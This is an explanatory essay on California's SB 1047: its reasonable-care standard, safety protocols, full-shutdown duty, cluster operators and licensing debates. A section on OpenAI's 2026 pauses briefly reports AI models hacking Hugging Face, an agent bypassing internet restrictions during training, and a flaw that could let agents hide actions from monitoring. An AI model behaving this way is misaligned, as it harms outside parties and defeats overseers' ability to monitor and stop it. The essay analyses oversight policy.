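Reasonable care is the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same circumstances. Mowshowitz borrows a legal reference site's example of a driver who speeds at night with her headlights off and runs a stop sign. Almost anyone would call her careless. Harder cases require a comparison between the danger and the cost of reducing it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula, in which a person is negligent if

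B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, the comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it avoids.

For example, suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will enable a cyberattack costing $500 million, and a $1 million security measure would halve that chance. The measure would cut the expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million. That reduction exceeds the measure's cost, so a developer that skipped it would look negligent. If the measure cost $10 million, skipping it would not be negligent under the formula.

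The formula shows why the standard gets stricter as the possible loss grows, even if the probability of harm, P, stays small. But courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and nobody could have reliably estimated P for a model that did not yet exist.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person "would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, but the comparison with a reasonable person gives it some content. A risk can be unreasonable because it is too large, or because the developer could have reduced it cheaply and did not.

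Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that AI developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty. That fairly describes what happens after an accident. But before an accident, usually nobody has a claim for damages, and tort law does not require a company to write or publish a safety plan.

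Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

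All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could lose its case despite having an excellent protocol if it had ignored that protocol, and one whose protocol had a gap might still win if it had investigated the risk seriously and documented its reasons.

The comparison with competitors would probably have mattered most in practice, since judges and jurors don't know from experience how a company should test an AI model. If one company began checking whether criminals could fine-tune its model to design weapons, a competitor that did not would have had to explain why. The comparison could also have lowered standards. If all the leading companies had dropped an expensive test at the same time, their protocols would still have been comparable.

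The words "not conclusive" give some protection against this, and they follow an established principle. In 1932 Hand's court found the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

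Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. California's Government Operations Agency would have issued its own guidance by 1 January 2027 and each year after. Lofgren complained that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter from the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice to members of Congress who opposed it. The letter said that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance and that NIST had released some in July 2024. The first point is correct, because a developer can consider guidance and reject it. The second is slightly overstated, because Wiener himself described the July document as a detailed draft.

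### The duties in section 22603(a)

A developer's first duty was to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections. These might include rules about which employees could access the model's weights, limits on how much data could leave the network, and guards at the data centre. The protections had to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification, so they had to account for both outside hackers and employees who might secretly fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards.

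The protections also had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception to gain a lasting foothold in a network. That definition fits a foreign intelligence service better than an ordinary criminal, so a company that had planned only for casual hackers would have fallen short. But the protections only had to be "reasonable", which allowed for the fact that a private company may be unable to keep out a determined intelligence service at a cost it could afford.

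After the capability to carry out a full shutdown, section 22603(a)(3) turned to the protocol itself, which had to do nine things.

| Paragraph | What the protocol had to do |
|---|---|
| (A) | Specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care |
| (B) | State its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance |
| (C) | Identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
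| (D) | Describe how the tests assessed the risks of modifications after training |
| (E) | Describe how the tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or create another covered model in a dangerous way |
| (F) | Describe how the developer would meet its obligations under the bill |
| (G) | Describe how the developer would implement the safeguards |
| (H) | Describe the conditions for a full shutdown |
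| (I) | Describe how the developer could change the protocol |

Paragraph (B) required commitments that an auditor could check, which ruled out statements of good intentions. For example, an auditor could check "No more than forty named employees can copy the weights, and a log records every copy" by counting the names and reading the log, but "We restrict access to our weights" is too vague to check.

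Paragraph (D) required a developer to consider more dangerous versions of the model than the one it planned to sell, including versions that someone had fine-tuned, connected to tools or data, or combined with other software. Testing only the version for sale would miss much of the danger. Brookings reports, for example, that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

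Paragraph (E) covers AI systems that help build other AI systems. A model might be harmless on its own but good enough at programming to help a criminal remove another model's safeguards. Paragraphs (F) and (G) overlap so much that a developer could probably have answered them together. Mowshowitz presumes that the repetition was meant to close loopholes.

He also points out that the bill's general definition of a protocol required very little. A document full of mockery would have qualified, as long as it dealt with managing risk and bound the company to follow it. The nine paragraphs contained the substantive requirements, but they left the choice of methods to the developer, and the bill named no test that every company had to run.

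The developer also had to implement the protocol "as written" and put senior staff in charge of compliance by employees and contractors. To skip one of its own tests, the developer first had to change the protocol using the procedure in paragraph (I).

The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use and for five years afterwards. This rule did not work well for a model used only internally, because the retention period depended on availability to others. The developer also had to review the protocol every year in light of the model's capabilities and industry best practices, and revise it if necessary.

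The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law made confidential. Trade secrets are a broad category that a company might have used to hide embarrassing details, but the Attorney General could ask for the full text and compare the two versions. The full text was exempt from California's public records law, so asking for it would not have made it public. After any material change to the protocol, the developer had 30 days to publish a new redacted copy.

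The last duty, in section 22603(a)(8), was to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. A developer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that it had fulfilled the other duties in section 22603(a). This duty was also the least predictable, since a company could not know in advance which missing measure a court would consider appropriate.

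### What had to be ready before training

A developer could not have met every requirement in section 22603(a) before training began, because one of them was an annual review. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the duties as applying "prior to and during training".

| Ready when training began | Continued afterwards |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity suited to the model's risks | Keeping it suitable as the model became more capable |
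| Capability for a full shutdown | Keeping that capability in working order |
| Written protocol with all nine contents | Annual review, with revisions if necessary |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | Following the protocol as written and monitoring compliance |
| Redacted protocol published and sent to the Attorney General | New redacted copy within 30 days of a material change |
| Other measures that reasonable care required at the time | Further measures as new risks appeared |
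| An unredacted copy on file | Keeping it, with dated revisions, for the required period |

Mowshowitz counts it as a benefit of publishing the protocols that the public would know when companies were training covered models. A company's first protocol would certainly have been a sign that a large training run was coming. Later runs might have been harder to spot, because the bill's definition allows one protocol to manage the risks of several covered models.

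### An illustration: one risk in a protocol

The following sketch of a section on biological weapons is hypothetical, including its numbers. It addresses the danger that someone with an undergraduate degree in biology could use the model to make and release a pathogen that kills many people.

The company commits to running the same experiment twice during training and once at the end. It recruits 100 people with biology degrees and divides them at random into two groups of 50. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model, with its safeguards removed and extra fine-tuning on biology papers. Everyone has two days to plan how to obtain, grow and spread a harmless organism that stands in for a dangerous one. Experts who don't know which participants had the model then judge whether each plan would work.

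The protocol takes action unless the experiment rules out an increase of 20 percentage points in the success rate. Suppose that 5 of the 50 people without the model succeed, and 10 of the 50 people with it. The success rates are 10% and 20%, so the observed increase is 10 points. With groups this small, however, chance could account for a good deal of the difference:

- standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) = about 0.071, or 7.1 points
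- 95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 7.1, or about −4 to +24 points

An increase of 20 points is within the interval, so the company has to act. The model would have passed if the protocol had used only the observed increase of 10 points. If 5 people had succeeded in each group, the interval would have run from about −12 to +12 points, and the company could have continued.

When the result requires action, the company moves the weights to a more isolated network, adds filters that block the relevant biology questions, and repeats the experiment with the filters on. Until the model passes, nobody may use it except for training and evaluation, and the company may not publish the weights. The head of safety makes the decision within five working days. The chief executive can order stricter measures but not weaker ones, and only the board can change the threshold.

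An auditor could check nearly all of this from records, as paragraph (B) required. The internet-only group also helps in applying the exclusion for public information, because it shows how far people can get without the model. The experiment still has weaknesses. A workable plan is far from a working pathogen, because laboratory work often fails for reasons that no written plan mentions. Another company might also reasonably choose a figure other than 20 points.

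### The objection that nobody can test for unknown abilities

The company in the illustration can design its experiment before training because biological weapons are a familiar danger. It is harder to design an experiment for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Lofgren wrote in her letter that, even for known dangers, standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped", and that no standardized evaluation could confirm with confidence that a system was capable of causing a critical harm. Opponents at the California Institute of Technology thought the bill required developers to show that a model was safe in every possible use, which they called "virtually impossible". Brookings judged that they had misread the bill, but agreed that such certainty could not be achieved and that developers struggle to find out everything a large model can do.

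Supporters replied that the bill required a testing procedure, not a finding that the model was safe. This reply depends on the August amendments. The June text from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required the protocol to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to predict before training which tests would be good enough. The enrolled bill required only a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. Developers would have had to record the details of specific tests before using or releasing the model. A developer that searched carefully would not have violated the duty merely by missing an ability.

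Gandhi argued that the bill required only reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Wiener argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law.

The reply is a good one because a company can plan a search for dangerous capabilities without knowing the result. The definition of critical harm strengthens the reply. A developer could start from the harms and work backwards, without having to list everything its model might learn to do. For example, it could ask what someone would need in order to cause mass casualties with a pathogen, then check whether the model supplied it. The protocol could also set aside time for experts to try to make the model do something dangerous without following a script, and name the person who must act on what they find.

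The objection is partly right. The category of "other grave harms" was open-ended, so a developer could not work backwards from a complete list. If a disaster happened, a court would judge the testing procedure after the missed danger had become obvious, and people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable those events were. The protocol's dated revisions would have given a careful developer some protection by showing what the developer and its competitors were worried about at the time.

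Lofgren's complaint about immature tests applies more strongly to the duties before release than to those before training. Before training, a company could describe the best tests then available and promise to improve them. Once training was finished, the company had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and a poor test could lead to the wrong conclusion.

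### Comparison with the companies' own frameworks

Much of this was already in companies' written policies. A 2025 press release from the California State Senate lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had voluntarily promised to establish safety and security protocols. The best-known such protocols are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They name dangerous abilities and describe how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use, which is roughly what paragraphs (C) and (G) required.

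In 2026 these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California. SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the "frontier AI framework" as a recast version of the safety and security protocol in an earlier draft of SB 53. The amendments that recast it also limited the framework duty to large developers, simplified what they had to disclose, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

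The largest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for a company's safety and security protocol. A company with an inadequate protocol would have broken the law even if it had followed the protocol fully. SB 53 requires a large company to keep the promises in its framework but imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

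Suppose a company finds the biology experiment in the illustration too slow and replaces it with a short multiple-choice quiz. If its framework is voluntary, it can make the change whenever it likes. SB 53 requires it to publish the revised framework and follow it. SB 1047 would also have required it to publish the change, and the new protocol would still have had to meet the standard of reasonable care. If its competitors were still running full experiments, the Attorney General could have used their protocols as evidence that a quiz was not enough.

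SB 1047 would also have required a yearly independent audit, which SB 53 does not. It would also have set a fixed deadline at the start of training, before the company could see any test results.

All of this depended on someone in the state government being able to tell a good protocol from a poor one. Mowshowitz explains that earlier drafts would have created the Frontier Model Division partly to bring people who understood these models into government. After the August amendments removed the division, the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to judge the protocols, with help from the auditors' reports and any experts they could hire.

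## The capability to shut a model down

Before training a covered model, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Section 22602(k) of the California Legislature's enrolled text defines a full shutdown as the end of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- the operation of a covered model that the developer controls;
- the operation of every covered model derivative that the developer controls.

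A developer that shut down a model could keep its weights and restart it later. Engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals during training, so a company that halts a run usually loses only the work done since the last copy.

A full shutdown takes much more work than halting a training run. A company may be running the same model for paying customers, for its own programmers and in automated tests, along with dozens of adapted versions. To stop them all, it needs an up-to-date list of the copies and a way to switch off each one. The bill left the method to the company and did not define "promptly".

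Read literally, the bill did not require a full shutdown to include versions that the company had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, because of the drafting error in the definition of a derivative. But a company that left those versions running in an emergency would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Having the capability and using it

Every developer of a covered model had to be able to shut it down, but the bill never listed the events that called for a shutdown. The February draft had tied shutdown to a safety determination by the developer. The enrolled bill instead required the developer to describe the conditions for a shutdown in detail in its safety and security protocol, and then follow the protocol as written.

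For example, a protocol might commit the company to halting a training run if the model opened a network connection that engineers could not explain within 30 minutes. It might require a full shutdown only if there was evidence that people were using the model to attack a power grid. An auditor could check whether either event had happened and how long the company took to react.

A court could probably also have ordered a shutdown in a serious enough case. According to Foley, the July version of the bill listed full shutdown and deletion of the model among the orders a court could make. The August amendments removed both from the list, as Calvin explains, but the enrolled text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

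Shutting down a model can cause harm, for example if a hospital network uses it to sort emergency calls. The bill required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown of a covered model. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical or economic security, public health or safety in California.

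The developer only had to consider the disruption a shutdown would cause, and could go ahead despite it. It might stop training at once, cut off ordinary users, and give a hospital that relied on the model an hour to switch to a backup. That approach fits the definition of a full shutdown awkwardly, because a shutdown is not full until the last copy stops. How much time the hospital could reasonably expect would depend on what the model was doing. The duty to consider disruption applied at the moment of shutdown, but a developer could hardly have met it and still acted promptly unless it already knew which customers depended on its model.

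### What a developer controls

The bill did not define "controlled", although the word determined how far a shutdown had to reach. On any reading, a developer controls a model that runs in its own data centre. It almost certainly also controls a model on servers it rents, since it can end its own programs on them.

A model on a customer's machines is much harder to classify. A bank might run a covered model in its own building, under a contract with the developer, so that its records never leave the premises. The developer has a good deal of control if the contract lets it suspend the licence and the software stops working unless it regularly contacts the developer. If the bank's machines have no outside connection, the developer can only ask the bank to stop.

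The bill's history favours a narrow reading. According to Transformer, Wiener said in 2024 that the shutdown provision applied only to models in the developer's possession, which would exclude the bank's copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that its June amendments let a developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of the model itself. A developer cannot do that with a bank's hardware. But the final text uses "controlled" rather than "possessed", so a court could have found that a working remote off-switch amounted to control.

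If control of a model depended on having a shutdown switch, a developer could have narrowed its duty by not building one. The separate duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" would have limited this loophole, because a court could have asked why a company had sent a customer a dangerous model with no way to stop it.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that a developer does not control copies of released weights that other people use, and so has no duty to shut them down. The summary was not part of the bill, but the ordinary meaning of "controlled" leads to the same result. The developer would still have had to be able to shut down any copies it ran on its own servers.

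The summary does not discuss stolen weights. A developer has no practical control over a stolen copy, even if it has a legal right to get the copy back, so a court would be unlikely to read the bill as requiring the developer to shut that copy down. The bill instead dealt with theft through its cybersecurity and incident reporting duties.

### The objection from open-weight developers

Earlier drafts were less clear about published weights. The committee called the shutdown requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing weights.

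The definition changed several times in response.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | All copies and derivatives on computers of the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, except under some standard licences |
| Committee's June amendments | Training, the covered model, and derivatives that the developer controlled |
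| Enrolled bill | Training, and the model and derivatives that the developer controlled |

The first wording was alarming if "a person" meant anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the legislature had never intended this, and that the draft of 5 June removed any doubt. That draft excluded models whose licence was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes a public licence that anyone can accept. The Chamber found the exclusion insufficient and too hard to interpret.

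The committee then dropped the exclusion and limited the shutdown requirement to derivatives under the developer's control. Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, developers also did not have to be able to shut down exact copies on other people's computers. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The enrolled bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself. This answered the objection to shutdown, but the dispute over open weights continued.

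Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, complained that the exception defeated the purpose of the rule. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, a full shutdown would stop the developer's own copies but not the copies that other people already had. The bill did not require developers to recall released weights, and no developer could have done so.

Opponents still thought the bill was too strict. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in August that the company remained concerned about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the duty to prevent dangerous modifications would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" after the August amendments.

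These critics had a point about the text, because the words "controlled by the developer" limited the duties on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but not the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. A company that kept its weights private could count its ability to switch off the model as a safeguard, while an open-weight developer had to meet the same standard without it. Whether that was unfair depends on whether the law should treat the two kinds of release alike or hold them to the same level of risk.

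### Operators of large computing clusters

Section 22604 placed a parallel duty on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach the bill's training threshold in about 11.6 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed. A cluster half the size would fall outside section 22604 but could still train a covered model in 58 days at 40% of full speed. A customer willing to wait could therefore have avoided the identity checks by renting a smaller cluster, but would still have had a developer's duties.

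An operator had to have written policies for any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model. The policies had to provide for:

- recording the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- checking the information again before each further use on that scale;
- keeping a record of the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, and when;
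- keeping records of the operator's own compliance for seven years, for the Attorney General to see on request;
- being able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

A supplier usually knows a customer that spends more than $100 million, so the checks would have added little work in most cases. They would have been most useful against a buyer using a shell company to hide its identity. To limit the personal information it collected, the operator could have asked a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. The maximum penalty would have been $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

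The wording left it somewhat unclear which customers the section covered. The test was whether a customer's computing "would be sufficient to train a covered model", but the section set no period for measuring it. A company that ran a popular chatbot on a large cluster, without training any models, might eventually use 10^26 operations. Read literally, the section would then have required the cluster's operator to check that company's identity too.

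The operator's shutdown capability could in principle have reached models beyond any developer's control. If a customer ran published or stolen weights on a rented cluster, the operator could have cut off the machines. But the duty to have this capability applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and running one copy of a finished model takes far less, possibly a few dozen chips or fewer. Section 22604 also did not specify when an operator had to use the capability, or require a protocol that did.

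### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, a real example of what stopping a frontier model involves. The first pause followed an incident in July in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score well.

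When OpenAI made the announcement, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company had stopped some research uses of its frontier models immediately after the incident, then decided case by case which could safely resume. It stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

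The second pause began on 20 September, after another incident during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

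Both pauses were OpenAI's own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said in August that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay its Astra model. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. According to Axios, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled the promise back in February 2026.

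Neither pause was a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it. The August pause left customer products running, and the September one also appears to have been internal. But the pauses show that a leading company can stop large training runs for days or weeks and then resume them, so this part of the duty was technically feasible.

OpenAI had expected the September run to halt automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had described a rule for its most serious alerts. Staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied to the September run, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

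If OpenAI had been subject to SB 1047 and its protocol had contained the 30-minute rule, an auditor could have recorded the delay as a violation. But even a precise rule works only if someone notices the problem. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

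## Whether the bill amounted to a licence to train

The final version of SB 1047 did not require a developer to get anyone's permission to train a covered model. Some opponents had described earlier drafts as requiring it, and in June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was accurate with respect to training, but some drafts gave the state much more influence over who could train a model than the final text did.

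### Licences and other forms of advance control

A licence is official permission that a person must have before doing something. Nobody may drive alone on a public road, for example, until the state has tested and approved them. The law can also control an activity in advance without requiring permission:

- Under self-certification, a person decides whether they meet a standard and signs a statement that they do.
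- Under a notification rule, a person tells an authority what they plan to do and can go ahead without waiting for an answer.
- A conditional ban forbids an activity in certain circumstances, and the person has to judge whether those circumstances apply. A driver who is too tired to drive safely must not drive, but no official checks first.
- A duty of care requires sensible precautions, and a court decides, usually after an accident, whether the person took enough of them.

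The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because an applicant for a licence has to keep waiting, whereas in the other cases the activity goes ahead unless someone steps in. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs an AI developer $4.8 million a day. If it stood idle for a month while an agency considered an application, the developer would lose about $144 million, roughly what a training run of 10^26 operations costs at that price.

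### The February draft

Under the bill's February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable one of the harms listed in the bill. It also had to leave a margin for safety and account for later changes such as fine-tuning.

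Because the model did not yet exist, the draft gave developers an easier way to make the determination. A developer could make it if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that the bill did not cover and that clearly had no hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had a determination. This helped companies that were behind the leaders, but not a company trying to build the best model in the world.

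A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, the state office that the bill then proposed. After this self-certification, it could train the model without meeting the other duties. The Division could read the certificate and advise the Attorney General, but could not approve or reject the certificate.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model. It first had to meet a list of duties much like those in the final bill, such as securing the weights and writing a protocol, and it had to send the protocol to the Division. But two of the requirements went further than the final bill:

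- The developer had to "refrain from initiating training" if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.
- The developer had to implement all applicable guidance from the Division, and its protocol had to meet any further criteria that the Division set.

The rule on refraining from training was a conditional ban that developers had to apply to themselves. The rule on guidance was closer to a licence, because the Division could have set criteria demanding enough to make training impractical for any developer without a determination. However, the Division would never have ruled on a particular model.

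### The changes from April to June

The California Legislature's text of 8 April still used the term "positive safety determination". It excused a developer that had made one mistakenly but in good faith, if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

Eight days later, the legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Its marked-up text of 16 April also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to consider whether its model qualified. The text does not show who asked for either change. Neither change had much effect on the duties before training, because a developer without an exemption had the same duties as before. The new name described the rule better, because qualifying was not a safety test that a model had to pass before training.

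Opponents kept using the old description. On 8 May a coalition of trade groups told senators in a letter, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), that the bill required developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". Such a requirement would have been close to a licence that developers issued to themselves. But even the February draft had only required a developer to find out whether it could make the determination, and that requirement had been removed by May.

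The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar mistake in its "catch-22" argument. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities before training could not claim the exemption, but it could still have trained the model if it met all the duties and did not judge the remaining risk unreasonable.

On 5 June the legislature made the exemption easier to claim. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability, rather than reasonably exclude the possibility. The amended text added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The legislature made the same change to the tests that a developer without an exemption had to describe in its protocol. Again, the marked-up text does not show who asked for the change.

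The Assembly committee made the larger changes later that month. It abolished the exemption, citing the Chamber's complaint that the exemption was impossible to obtain. The committee also saw little sense in completely exempting some models above a certain size when the bill was based on the assumption that all such models were inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would now have to meet the duties before training.

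The committee also removed the ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers instead had to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent such risks. If no measure could make a model safe enough, a court might still have decided that a careful company would not have trained it, but the bill no longer explicitly banned training it. The committee also changed the duty to implement guidance into a duty to consider it. After June, the state had no obvious way to block training by setting conditions a company could not meet.

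### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit an industry with established best practices, but AI safety had none. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a product for the first time had still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong precautions.

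In its letter, Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol but letting them decide what it contained. If a poor protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted models with laptops. Courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on it, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented the attack, but a developer can train a model to avoid helping.

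The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's requests in August. According to the Los Angeles Times, Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account. The table compares the main requests with the enrolled bill.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
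| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Adopted, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Expect less detail about tests before training | Partly adopted: developers had to record replicable details before use or release |
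| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Rejected |
| Drop the identity checks by operators of computing clusters | Rejected |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Rejected |

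Abolishing the Division meant that developers no longer had to send their protocols to a specialist regulator before training. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered more, because developers would now be judged on their conduct instead of having to give assurance about the result. Anthropic had asked for reasonable care as a test of liability after a catastrophe, but the legislature also applied it to the duties before training.

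Removing the perjury penalty had almost no effect on those duties. Under the February version of the bill, a developer that certified a model as safe before training would have risked perjury. After the committee abolished the exemption, the penalty applied only to statements of compliance that developers made after putting a model into use. An executive might still have had to swear, much later, that the company had prepared properly for training.

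House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had opposed the bill, told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, on 19 August that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. Two days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

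One remaining concern it raised was that regulation might return through the audits. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on protocols would not have been binding, but its rules for auditors would have been, and auditors would have had to check whether developers had taken reasonable care. The agency could therefore have influenced what a protocol needed to contain. This would still not have been a licence, because a company could have continued training after a bad audit and would not have had to accept the auditor's recommendations. But the Attorney General could have used the audit report as evidence in court.

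The next table classifies the main versions of the bill by the forms of control described above. Its last two columns show what the state could seek if a developer broke the rules without causing harm or an imminent threat.

| Version | Form of control before training | Penalty? | Injunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Self-certification, or notification with specific duties and a conditional ban | Yes | No |
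| 16 April and 5 June | The same, but claiming the exemption was optional | Yes | No |
| Committee's June amendments | Notification, with specific duties and a standard of reasonable assurance | Yes | No |
| Enrolled bill | Notification, with specific duties and a standard of reasonable care | No | Yes |

The early drafts were a little less clear than the table suggests. They required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction, but listed full shutdown orders separately, among "other relief", without repeating that condition. The Assembly committee read the condition as applying to shutdown orders too.

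### Training without a protocol

If the bill had become law, a company that began a $140 million training run in 2026 without writing the required protocol would plainly have broken section 22603(a) of the enrolled text, even if the run finished and nobody was hurt.

Section 22606 allowed a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". In other cases, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, a formal declaration that the company had broken the law, and the state's legal costs.

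If the violation had met one of the conditions, the maximum penalty would have depended on the market cost of the computing used to train the model:

- first violation: 10% × $140 million = $14 million
- later violation: 30% × $140 million = $42 million

A court could have imposed less than these maximums. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so a company that had neither a protocol nor a way to shut the model down might have committed one violation or two. If it was two, the maximum would have been $56 million ($14 million plus $42 million). The $10 million cap for operators of computing clusters did not apply to developers. Violations before 2026 would have carried no civil penalty, even if someone had been hurt.

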